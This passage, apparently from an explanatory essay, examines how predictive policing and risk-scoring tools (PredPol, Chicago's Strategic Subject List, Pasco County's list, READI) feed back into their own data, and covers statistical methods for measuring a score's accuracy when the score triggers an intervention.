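In Los Angeles, officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analyst's, 326 against 169 after an adjustment for the number of days. Across the divisions as a whole, they made slightly fewer arrests on the algorithm's days, 5,325 against 5,470. The algorithm's map seems to have changed where officers made arrests without increasing the total.

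The doubling could have occurred without officers looking harder, because officers sent to blocks with more crime would probably make more arrests there. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 2.2 times as large a share of the target crimes as the analyst's, even when officers did not have the map being tested.

Brantingham and colleagues tried to allow for this by dividing arrests by reported crimes. The ratio was about the same for both maps in two divisions and lower for the algorithm's map in the third. But this calculation can hide a detection effect. Suppose a set of boxes has 100 recorded crimes and 10 arrests. If patrols discover another 50 crimes and make five arrests for them, the ratio is still 10%, although recorded crime has risen by 50%.

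The paper mainly examined whether the algorithm changed the racial mix of arrests. Across the divisions it did not, and Black people made up 41% of arrests on both algorithm and control days. Inside the boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 82 on control days to 182 on algorithm days, of Latino people from 67 to 112 and of white people from 20 to 32. The Black share was higher in the algorithm's boxes, at 56% against 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for division. Because both groups of officers had a map, the trial can't show whether directed patrols in general changed who was arrested. It also has no data on stops that did not lead to an arrest.

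Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes they did not, and found more signs of unequal enforcement. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell by 0.34 per 1,000 boxes, while those of Black people hardly changed. Relative to each group's usual number of arrests, the difference between the groups was significant only at the 10% level inside the boxes, but it was clearer when the surrounding boxes were included. Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.78 per 1,000 boxes, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.62, and a disproportionate share of the additional traffic arrests were of Black people. These findings are consistent with the Los Angeles result, because two maps can produce a similar mix of arrests even if using either one changes that mix.

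Calls about gunfire also rose, by 0.58 per 1,000 boxes (interval 0.07 to 1.09), compared with an average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that officers may have heard shots themselves, or that residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. Either would be a detection effect. Jabri also takes the rise as a sign that officers were visiting the boxes, but the evidence is indirect.

### Did the new records change the next forecast?

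The Los Angeles software refitted its model at 4 a.m. every day, using the previous year's crime reports. The model had no information about patrols, so it could not correct for their effect on those reports.

The trial can't show how much the patrols altered later forecasts. Officers followed the algorithm's map on some days and the analyst's on others, in the same streets, and all their patrols affected the same crime records. The trial had no second copy of the model trained on records unaffected by the algorithm's patrols. The forecasts were stable, with 62% of the boxes on a given day's map still there 30 days later. Feedback could produce that stability, but so could lasting differences in crime between blocks.

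HunchLab also used recent crime data in Philadelphia. Shreveport's model used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from a research centre on policing. The arrest records made a feedback loop like the one in the urn model more likely in Shreveport, but comparing crime totals cannot show whether one occurred.

Jabri's study comes closest because gunfire calls were one of the inputs to the forecast. Patrols seem to have increased these calls by 0.58 per 1,000 boxes and reduced serious crimes, most types of which were also inputs, by 2.9. If the model weighted all records equally, a box sent to officers would have about 2.3 fewer records per 1,000 shifts and would tend to fall in the ranking. This calculation is rough because both estimates are uncertain and the serious crimes include some burglaries that the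 old forecast left out. It suggests that the forecast was self-negating on balance, although one based on gunfire calls alone could have been self-fulfilling.

None of these studies measured the last step in the loop, in which crime records affected by patrols change later forecasts. A department could test this step by randomly assigning some districts to follow a regularly retrained forecast and others to follow a fixed map. If forecasts for the two groups diverged, a survey of crime victims could help show whether the forecasts had moved closer to or further from the true pattern of crime.

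### What a hit rate can show

Police and vendors often judge a forecast by its hit rate, the share of its predictions that are followed by a matching crime. Suppose a forecast names 1,000 boxes, and 10 of them would have a reported burglary if officers stayed away. The hit rate without patrols is 1%. If patrols deter the burglaries in four of those 10 boxes, the rate falls to 0.6%. If they deter none but discover otherwise unreported burglaries in four other boxes, it rises to 1.4%. If both happen, the rate is 1%, the same as without patrols.

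A low hit rate can therefore mean that the forecast was poor or that the patrols worked. The share of all crimes that fall inside the boxes is ambiguous in the same way. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of target crimes when officers had the analyst's map and 3.9% when they had the algorithm's. Mohler and colleagues interpret the fall as deterrence, which is plausible, but the difference is between 46 crimes and 38 and could easily be chance. Ratcliffe and colleagues reported HunchLab's accuracy only for districts where officers had no forecasts, because patrols might have distorted it elsewhere.

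In a silent test, officers never see the forecasts, so the forecasts cannot change the crimes they predict. Mohler and colleagues ran one with Kent Police in England over 58 days in early 2013. The boxes chosen by the algorithm contained 9.8% of target crimes in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, while those chosen by an analyst contained 6.8% and 4.0%. This is good evidence that the algorithm was more accurate than that analyst, but it does not show whether acting on its forecasts would have reduced crime.

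Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, accidentally came close to running a silent test. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,760 of PredPol's forecasts with crime reports from February to December 2018. An officer was in the predicted area during the predicted shift for only 129 of them. City officials said even those visits were coincidences, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Captain David Guarino did not believe the department had used the software "that often, if at all".

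The Markup set aside the 129 visited boxes and found that fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift. The hit rate was below 0.5% overall, 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries. Deterrence can't explain such low figures, because the rate would still have been under 1% even if all 129 visits had prevented a crime that would have counted as a hit.

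However, PredPol's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant, Larry Brown, saying he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. If officers often patrolled them without the dispatchers recording it, deterrence could have lowered the hit rate after all. Guarino told The Markup that he did not know how Brown had reached his conclusions about the software.

A hit rate below 1% is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. PredPol issued 80 forecasts a day for a city that recorded about 1.1 crimes a day of the forecast types (336 in all). If each crime could match only one forecast, perfect forecasts would have had a hit rate of 1.4%. In Jabri's jurisdiction, the boxes also had a rate under 1% (9.3 serious crimes per 1,000), yet sending officers there seems to have prevented some crime.

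The software's forecasts for Plainfield did about twice as well as chance for burglaries and more than ten times better than chance for robberies and aggravated assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 670 boxes. A randomly chosen box and shift would have had a robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05% of the time, even with the slightly enlarged boxes The Markup used. The Markup's conclusion that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" is therefore fair for burglaries but too harsh for robberies and assaults.

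Random boxes are an easy standard to beat, however, because officers already know many of the places where crime is common. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. A more practical measure is the share of crimes that had a matching forecast, which in Plainfield was only 34 of 336 relevant crimes, or 10%. Officers would have had to stay in every box for every full shift to be present at all 34.

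Because the Plainfield police hardly acted on the forecasts, the results there are fairly clean evidence that the forecasts were of little use to the department, but they provide no evidence about feedback. The Markup's comparison of forecasts and arrests in 11 other departments is harder to interpret. Arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast, but there were no adequate records of where officers had gone. Patrols may have produced no extra arrests, or officers may have ignored the forecasts.

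### Forecasting by place in 2026

Several early users have stopped using the software. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company was based, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which also owns HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

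These changes make it harder to tell which departments still use forecasts. The United States has no national register of police forecasting software, and a department can buy a patrol-planning system without using its predictions. San Ramon, California, for example, chose a version of Geolitica's product that showed where officers had been but not where to go.

Some newer mapping programmes are designed to identify why crime happens in particular places. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, combines crime records with land-use data. In Newark, New Jersey, it linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose lots for new homes, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Such changes may reduce crime without bringing in officers who would record more of it, so they carry less risk of a detection effect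 than patrols.

In Britain, Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, but the government has since begun funding a larger crime-forecasting system. In August 2025 it announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive map that would forecast crime across England and Wales using police, council and social-services data. The prototypes were due by April 2026, and the government wants the full system running by 2030. If police patrol the places the map highlights, its hit rate will be as hard to interpret as PredPol's unless some forecasts are withheld from officers.

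## Police lists of people predicted to be at risk

Some police forces have used risk scores to list people instead of places. Officers can use these lists to choose whom to watch, question or visit, and any arrests that follow go on those people's records. Because most offences never lead to an arrest, this closer attention can greatly increase listed people's arrests and charges for real offences, even if they offend no more than others. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) report in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* that Chicago police made an arrest in 26% of homicides and 5% of non-fatal shootings in 2016.

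### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department began scoring people in 2012, using models that researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built with federal money. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The same three researchers had evaluated Shreveport's forecasts.

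The first model estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim from two counts. One was the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with the person. The other was the number who had been arrested not with the person but with one of their fellow arrestees. Both counts covered five years and gave recent links more weight. For people with many links, the formula produced estimates thousands of times the general public's risk. This was probably an artefact of the curve the developers had fitted, so they capped the estimates at 500 times the public's risk.

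The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone whose score reached the cap. Its operations centre then changed the selection using intelligence gathered by officers. In March 2013 it sent district commanders a list of 426 people.

Although the model predicted victims, the department treated the people on the list as "persons of interest" and gave commanders little guidance on what to do with them. In seven districts, officers sought out listed people at their homes or elsewhere. In ten, officers made contact if they noticed someone on the list, and the other five did some of both. In one district, police and a representative of a non-profit that coordinated services delivered letters warning people of their risk. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas, and more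 than two thirds did not mention the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer.

The department refused to choose people at random, and it had not kept to its cut-off, which ruled out a regression discontinuity. But it had left off the list some people who scored as high as those on it. Saunders and colleagues started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted them to resemble the listed group in age, past arrests, contact with police and other characteristics. The weighted comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273. They also adjusted for the listed group's somewhat higher risk scores.

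The table gives the results for the following year. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Listed people relative to comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
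| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.61 |
| Contact card filled in by an officer | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |

The study found no sign that the list protected people, though it was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. After the launch, the city had about four fewer homicides a month. But the researchers found an even larger fall when they assumed that the list had started in any of the previous six months, so the decline had begun before the launch. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so protecting everyone on it would have prevented fewer than 1% of the killings.

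### Why listed people had more arrests for shootings

The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This could have raised arrests of listed people even if they fired no more shots than before. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have "improved justice by identifying more perpetrators", but the study counted arrests, not convictions, so it can't show whether police arrested the right people.

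Closer surveillance could also have led to more arrests. Officers recorded more contact with listed people, although some of the increase may only mean that they filled in more contact cards because commanders had asked for contact. Saunders and colleagues estimated how much of the effect on shooting arrests came through this extra contact and found that it was close to zero. This counts against street stops as the explanation, but contact cards would not record a detective's decision to investigate someone.

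There is only weak evidence that being listed provoked people into committing more shootings. Nine listed people were arrested for a shooting, but the list could not have caused any shooting that came before it. The researchers had dates for only five of the nine, and four of those shootings came after the list. The proportion was similar among unlisted people (60 of 68). If listed people had become more involved in gun violence, they might also have become victims more often, but they did not.

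The operations centre's choices may also have affected the arrest figures. If officers added people they already suspected of shootings, those people would have had more arrests even without the list. The weighting could not correct for this because the data did not record officers' suspicions.

Finally, the result may be due to chance. It is based on nine people with shooting arrests in the listed group and five in the matched group. If the groups had been the same size, these counts would give a ratio of 1.8. The statistical adjustments raised the ratio to 2.88, although one might expect adjusting for the listed group's higher risk scores to lower it. The study also tested five outcomes related to gun violence, and a simple correction for this raises the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.07. Police using the list for leads could plausibly explain the result, but nine people with shooting arrests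 are too few to establish that it does.

If the list did cause the extra arrests, those arrests also made it look more accurate. In the year after the launch, 29 of the 426 people on the list, or 6.8%, were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. At a ratio of 2.88, about six of the nine people arrested for a shooting would not have been arrested without the list. Excluding them, the figure would have been about 5.4%, so about a fifth of the apparent successes would have resulted from the police response. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had raised this objection on her blog, mathbabe. In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), she recalls complaining that police arrested people on their lists and then cited the arrests as evidence that the lists were accurate.

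### Scores for 400,000 people

Later versions covered far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The department scored everyone it had arrested in the four years before the calculation, including people with no history of violence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score.

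These versions predicted whether a person would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. Their inputs included past victimisation, age at the latest arrest, and arrests for weapons offences and violence. An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. If a high score led police to arrest someone, that arrest could raise the person's next score.

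Scores could also affect charges. The department used them to help choose people for "custom notifications", which were meant to connect them with social services. But people who received a notification could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Two people caught with the same kind of gun might face different charges because only one had received a notification. That person's record would then show a more serious charge, even though the offence was no more serious. The inspector general did not measure how often notifications led to different charges. District commanders could also consider the score when choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution, and from March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read.

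The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, which interrupted the feedback: a person's score could neither rise after new arrests nor fall if they stayed out of trouble. Some staff also misunderstood what the scores meant. One commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16% as confirmed members.

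By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department was using version 5. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the pilot is poor evidence about the scores that hundreds of thousands of people later received. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grants expired. The custom notifications continued without the scores, and people who received a notification could still face harsher charges.

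### Repeated visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used criminal histories, school records and child-welfare records to identify people it expected to commit crimes. The programme began in 2011, according to Southern Legal Counsel, a law firm that later sued for its records. The programme's documents classed pupils as "at risk" if they got one D in a semester, missed three or four days in a quarter, or had been the victim of a personal crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program*.

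Deputies repeatedly visited people on a list of "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and their families. The fullest account comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented four residents in a federal lawsuit. The firm is partisan, but it quotes the settlement and internal documents obtained through the case. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes deputies looking for reasons to issue citations, such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and tinted car windows. In one video, a deputy tells a woman that she is getting citations because her son is on the list.

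Darlene Deegan, one of the four residents, received $3,000 in fines after the programme flagged her son, who was addicted to opioids, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The fines are evidence of how often deputies came to her house, but they don't show that she broke more rules than neighbours whose gardens nobody inspected.

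Some visits also led to arrests, according to the residents. Robert Jones, another of the four, told the television station WFLA that deputies "were doing anything they could to take me to jail" and eventually arrested him. In an internal email quoted by Wilson, a deputy said the aim was to get people on the list "to move away or go to prison". Another deputy's performance review credited him with helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses. If a listed person moves to another county, any later offences will usually appear in that county's records. Crime in Pasco would then seem to fall even if the person offended as often as before.

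Because the office used criminal histories, an arrest during a visit could raise a person's score or keep them on the list, which would bring more visits. A parent's citation for long grass would not go on the child's criminal record, but if fines or an eviction disrupted the family and the child missed three days of school, those absences alone could put the child in the "at risk" category. It is not known how often either happened. The lawsuit concerned the residents' rights, not the accuracy of the scores. A Florida appeal court found that the sheriff's office had unlawfully withheld documents about the programme.

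The office settled in December 2024, on the eve of the trial. It admitted that deputies had gone beyond the permission any visitor has to knock on a door, which violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. It also admitted violating the residents' rights to family association and due process. The office agreed to pay the four residents $105,000 and never to run a similar programme, as the journalist Mitch Perry reported. It did not admit that particular arrests were unfounded or that its predictions were wrong. In a statement to Reason, it said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe". The settlement does not show whether the visits changed how often listed people offended.

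### Predicting who will be shot

Chicago's police records have also been used to decide whom to help. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 20 years of these records to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. They tested it on 327,181 people in a later period. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) were shot, compared with 0.9% of everyone tested and about 0.2% of the city's population.

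They chose being shot as the label because it depends much less on police decisions than being arrested for a shooting does. Most people with gunshot wounds seek medical care, and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report these injuries to the police. An arrest requires the police to identify a suspect, which they may do more often in some groups than in others.

The predictions for Black people matched the rates at which they were shot, even though they are overrepresented in police records. Past arrests helped to identify future victims. The 4,244 people with the highest scores included 486 future victims under the full model, compared with 432 under a model without people's own arrest histories. A biased record can therefore help predict an outcome that is recorded well, but a model trained to predict arrests will reproduce any bias in who gets arrested.

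Of the 500 people the model ranked at highest risk, five in six were not shot, and a third of the city's shooting victims had too little contact with police to receive a score. The model predicts risk under existing policing and services, not the risk people would face without them. Heller and colleagues argue against using it to direct police, because they can't tell how well the risk of being shot predicts the risk of shooting someone else. A wrongly directed police visit can harm the person and the neighbourhood, whereas a wrongly offered place in a social programme wastes money.

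### Jobs and therapy instead of visits

A related model chose some of the men for Bhatt and colleagues' randomised trial of the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI). READI offered 18 months of paid work, together with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts behind their reactions. The model selected 1,232 men, outreach workers referred 878, and 346 were leaving jail or prison or were on parole. Half of each group, chosen by lottery, received an offer to join READI. The researchers did not give the police the names the model had selected.

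The men were in great danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group over the next 20 months. Of the men offered a place, 55% started the programme, ranging from 37% of those selected by the model to 78% of those referred by outreach workers.

READI had no detectable effect on the main outcome, an index that combined shooting victimisations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. The table gives the estimated effects of taking part in READI on two components of the index. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and are not adjusted for multiple tests.

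| Change per 100 participants | Shooting and homicide victimisations | Shooting and homicide arrests |
|---|---|---|
| All men | −1.3 (−6.0 to 3.3) | −2.2 (−4.3 to −0.1) |
| Selected by the model | +6.4 (−3.9 to 16.6) | −1.3 (−5.8 to 3.1) |
| Referred by outreach workers | −5.6 (−10.8 to −0.4) | −3.3 (−5.7 to −0.9) |
| Leaving jail or prison, or on parole | −3.6 (−14.7 to 7.6) | −0.5 (−5.8 to 4.9) |

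Across all the men, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but this result is not significant after adjustment for testing three components (p = 0.13). Among men referred by outreach workers, arrests fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%, with adjusted p-values of 0.03 and 0.08. The UChicago Crime Lab (2025) calls the reductions in this group "unequivocal and substantial". They are substantial, but "unequivocal" is too strong for a result from one of three groups in a single trial, although the researchers had planned to compare the groups before they saw the results.

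The model selected men with a higher predicted risk than the outreach workers did, 14% against 9%. But in the control group, similar shares became involved in violent gun crime: 17% of the men selected by the model and 15% of those referred by outreach workers. Outreach workers apparently knew about dangers that did not appear in police records. Among the men they referred, the benefits were concentrated in those the model also rated as high risk. Using both to select men may therefore work better than using either alone, though this analysis was exploratory. The results for men selected by the model are too imprecise to show whether READI helped them, partly because few of them started the programme.

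The fall in arrests could in principle reflect a change in policing instead of behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues assume that READI did not change the chance of arrest for a given offence. This seems reasonable for shootings, and the parallel fall in victimisations among outreach referrals makes a real reduction in violence more likely in that group. But their estimate of READI's value depends heavily on the assumption. They estimate that READI saved society at least $182,000 per participant and cost about $52,000, and about 70% of the $182,000 comes from harm attributed to participants on the basis of their arrests.

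### Opposite effects on the next model's data

The Chicago list and READI both began with predictions about who would be involved in gun violence, but the list seems to have increased arrests while READI seems to have reduced them. Suppose two groups of 100 men would each have 3.4 arrests for shootings or homicides without intervention, the estimated rate for comparable men in the READI control group. If the police list multiplied arrests by 2.88, the first group would have 9.8. If READI prevented 2.2 arrests, the second would have 1.2. A model trained on those arrests would rate the first group about eight times as risky as the second, although they started out the same. This calculation is crude because both estimates are uncertain and the studies covered different periods and slightly different offences.

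The two groups would differ much less if the model were trained on victimisations. From a starting rate of 11.1 victimisations per 100 men, the estimated effects would bring the rate to 8.9 in the listed group and 9.7 in the READI group, and neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. Victimisation counts are harder for the police to inflate, but effective help can still lower them. Among men referred through outreach, victimisations fell from an estimated 13.2 per 100 to 7.6, so a model retrained on the participants would underestimate the risk that similar men face without the programme. Outcomes in READI's control group would give a better estimate.

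## Measuring accuracy when the score triggers action

The READI trial could estimate the risk men faced without the programme because a lottery had excluded half of them. Most agencies have no such group. They compare last year's scores with last year's outcomes and publish one accuracy figure, which readers can mistake for the answer to three separate questions.

### What an agency might want to know

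An agency deciding whom to help first, or which of two scores to buy, needs to know how well a score ranks people by the risk they would face without help. A budget office needs to know how well the score forecasts outcomes under present practice, because next year's demand for foster homes or summer-school places depends on the help people actually get. Officials deciding whether to keep paying for the score need to know whether using it improves outcomes.

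Even a perfect ranking by untreated risk settles whom to help only if the agency wants to put the greatest need first, because the people at highest risk do not always benefit most from the available help. Raji and colleagues note that untreated risk is easier to estimate than benefit, and that putting the worst-off first reflects a widely held value. They want agencies to choose openly between prioritizing need and prioritizing benefit, rather than adopt whichever priority is built into the tool they buy.

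Suppose an agency scores 1,000 people and flags 200. Without help, 40% of the flagged people and 5% of the others would have a bad outcome, or 80 flagged people and 40 others. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 80/200, or 40%. Sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome who were flagged, is 80/120, or 67%. If the agency helps everyone it flags and this halves their risk, only 40 flagged people have the outcome. Precision then falls to 20% and sensitivity to 50%, although the scores are the same.

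The agency should use the lower figures for its budget, planning for 80 bad outcomes next year instead of 120, but it should not use them to judge who needs help. It can recover the original figures by withholding help from a random half of the flagged group.

| | Outcomes, flagged | Outcomes, others | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets help | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 40% | 67% |
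| All flagged people get help | 40 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 20% | 50% |
| A random half get help: everyone's records | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 30% | 60% |
| A random half get help: unhelped people only | 40 of 100 | 40 of 800 | 40% | 50% |
| A random half get help: unhelped flagged people counted twice | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 40% | 67% |

Dropping the helped people from the records restores precision but not sensitivity, because it leaves too few flagged people in the data. Counting each unhelped flagged person twice, once for themselves and once for a helped person like them, restores both. With only 100 people in the unhelped half, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 30% to 50%.

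The lottery also shows that the help works, since 20% of the helped half have the outcome, compared with 40% of the unhelped half. The score's value, however, depends on what the agency would do without one. Suppose the help halves anyone's risk. If the agency would otherwise have given the 200 places to people at random, it would have prevented 12 bad outcomes instead of 40. If its caseworkers would have chosen people with an average risk of 35%, it would have prevented 35, so using the score prevents only five more.

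### Estimating untreated risk from ordinary records

Agencies that have never run a lottery can sometimes estimate the same quantities from existing records. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) redefines precision, sensitivity and calibration in terms of Y(0), the outcome without the intervention. Precision becomes the share of flagged people who would have the outcome if the agency did not intervene.

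One way to estimate it is inverse weighting, a general form of the double counting above. If staff helped three quarters of the people with a given set of features, each unhelped person with those features counts four times. The method assumes that helping one person doesn't change another's outcome, that the data include everything that affected both the decision to help and the untreated risk (exchangeability), and that everyone had some chance of going without help (positivity).

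Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose the agency's staff helped the half of the 200 flagged people who were in more danger, and nobody recorded why they chose them. Without help, the risk would have been 50% in the helped half and 30% in the other half. Weighting the unhelped people would then give a precision of 30% instead of 40%, and nobody could detect the error from the records.

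Coston and colleagues prefer a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines weighting with a model of untreated risk. Each person counts as

ŝ + [(1 − T)/(1 − π)] × (Y − ŝ),

where ŝ is the untreated risk that the model predicts, T is 1 if the person got help and 0 otherwise, π is the chance of help for someone with the same features, and Y is the recorded outcome. Helped people count as ŝ, because the second term is zero for them.

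The formula can give the right answer even if the model is wrong. Suppose a coin toss decided who got help, so π is 0.5, and the model predicts a risk of 0.30 for flagged people when their true untreated risk is 0.40. The 100 helped people count as 0.30 each. The unhelped people count as 1.70 if they had the outcome and −0.30 if they did not, which averages 0.50. The average for all 200 is therefore 0.40, the true untreated risk. The estimate would also be right if the model were correct and π were wrong, but not if both were wrong or if exchangeability failed.

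Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. The outcome they predicted was whether anyone would report the family again within six months. They trained one model on all the calls, as is usual, and another only on calls that screeners had not referred for investigation, so that it would estimate the risk without an investigation.

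When the researchers compared the two models with the recorded outcomes, the usual model looked better and the other seemed to overestimate risk. The doubly robust test reversed this result and indicated that the usual model underestimated untreated risk, because it had learned from investigated families whose risk had fallen after services. On this reading, standard practice would have led the county to choose the wrong model, and the families it missed would have been those whom an investigation helped most.

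The researchers had no record of untreated outcomes to confirm this, so they checked the models against caseworkers' later decisions. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the usual model would catch just over half of the cases in which a child was later placed in foster care, while the model of untreated risk would catch 73%. In predicting placement, the usual model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the model of untreated risk had an AUC of 0.62.

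These checks favour the model of untreated risk, but neither placements nor repeat reports measure harm directly. Exchangeability is more plausible here than in many datasets because the features included the risk and danger ratings that staff recorded for each call. Something in the caller's account that no rating captured may still have influenced a screener's decision.

### When a fixed cut-off decides who gets help

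Inverse weighting fails if an agency helps everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it. In the worked example, every flagged person is then certain to get help, so there are no unhelped flagged people to count twice, and the weight they would receive, 1/(1 − 1), is undefined. The doubly robust formula still produces a number, but for flagged people it is the model's prediction, extrapolated from people with a risk of 5%.

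Such rules are common. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra support after discharge to patients who score above 10 on the LACE index, which measures readmission risk.

Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases in which the decision was nearly certain, arguing that staff who already know what to do don't need a score. This makes sense for decisions that people made before the agency had a score. Once the score itself makes the decision certain, the same rule would remove the flagged group from the test, even though this is the group whose risk the agency most needs to check.

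Giving staff more discretion to override scores helps with positivity but makes exchangeability harder to believe. After Allegheny's tool launched, screeners still screened out about 18% of the children in the high-risk group, so researchers can study some high-scoring cases that weren't investigated. But the screeners presumably had reasons for screening out those children, which would make their cases less like the rest.

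Medical research faces the same problem. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considered testing its predictions by inverse weighting, but its data supported neither of the assumptions this method requires, positivity and exchangeability. Its main tests instead assumed that its own estimates of the treatment's effects were correct. The paper acknowledges that a test without this circularity remains difficult to find.

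### Using both arms of a trial

A trial that assigns help at random meets the conditions by design. Analysts then usually test the score on the control group alone, which wastes the data on everyone who got help. They could instead calculate the AUC separately in each arm and average the two, weighting by the share of people in each, but Chen and colleagues show that this introduces a bias:

true AUC − average AUC = αδ − βσ, with

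α = πτ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁)/[μ₁(1 − μ₁)] and β = π/[μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

Here π is the share of people who get help, μ₀ and μ₁ are the outcome rates without and with help, and τ is μ₁ − μ₀. The true AUC, which is the AUC without help, exceeds 0.5 by δ. The covariance between people's rank on the score and the change in their risk from help is σ, which is negative if help lowers risk most for people with high scores.

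Suppose the agency in the worked example offers help to a random half of all 1,000 people, and the help halves the risk of flagged people but does nothing for the others. Then μ₀ is 0.12, μ₁ is 0.08, δ is 0.265 and σ is −0.016, and the formula gives a bias of 0.05. A direct calculation agrees, since the AUC is 0.77 in the control arm and 0.66 in the helped arm, and the average of 0.71 is about 0.05 too low. If the help halved everybody's risk, flagged or not, the bias would be less than 0.01. The bias therefore depends heavily on whether risk falls most for the people with high scores.

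The bias can also lead an agency to choose the worse of two scores. Consider 200 people with a 40% risk that help would halve, 200 with a 35% risk that help would not change, and 600 with a 5% risk that help would not change. One score flags the first 200 people and has a true AUC of 0.65. A rival score flags the second 200 and has a true AUC of 0.62. In the helped arm of a trial, the AUCs would be 0.55 and 0.67. Averaged over two equal arms, they would be 0.60 and 0.64. The rival would appear more accurate because the programme can't help the people it flags.

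Chen and colleagues remove the bias by reweighting the group that received help so that it resembles a group that did not. They do this in two ways and average the results. In the first, they use the control group to fit a model of a person's risk without help, then count a helped person with a predicted risk of 0.4 as four tenths of a person with the outcome and six tenths of a person without it. In the second, they start from the helped people's recorded outcomes and correct them for the estimated effect of the help.

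The researchers tested the method on 15,806 patients with urinary infections. Laboratories had tested each patient's bacteria against several antibiotics, so the researchers knew the result under both drugs they compared and could check their estimates against the true results. With up to about 1,000 patients, the reweighted estimates ranked competing models more accurately than the control group alone did. Simple averaging ranked them less accurately.

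They also used a real trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, which randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive follow-up phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer score predicted readmission better than the LACE index. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual method needed more than 1,000 patients, 423 of them in the control group, while the reweighted method needed 200.

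That fivefold saving would matter to a school district or a small county. But the method defines some of its positive cases by a model's predictions, so if that model makes a mistake, the method could favour any score that makes the same one. The Michigan data can't rule this out, because nobody knows the true AUC of either score. Chen and colleagues advise users to check the quality of the underlying models first, which is difficult with only 200 patients.

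### Scores and cut-offs that keep changing

When a trial isn't possible, a regression discontinuity such as the one in Wisconsin can estimate what an intervention does for people near the cut-off. The standard method assumes that the score and the cut-off are fixed, but agencies often update both. The outcomes of earlier patients or pupils then affect the scores of later ones, and a score of 0.3 in March may not mean the same as 0.3 in June.

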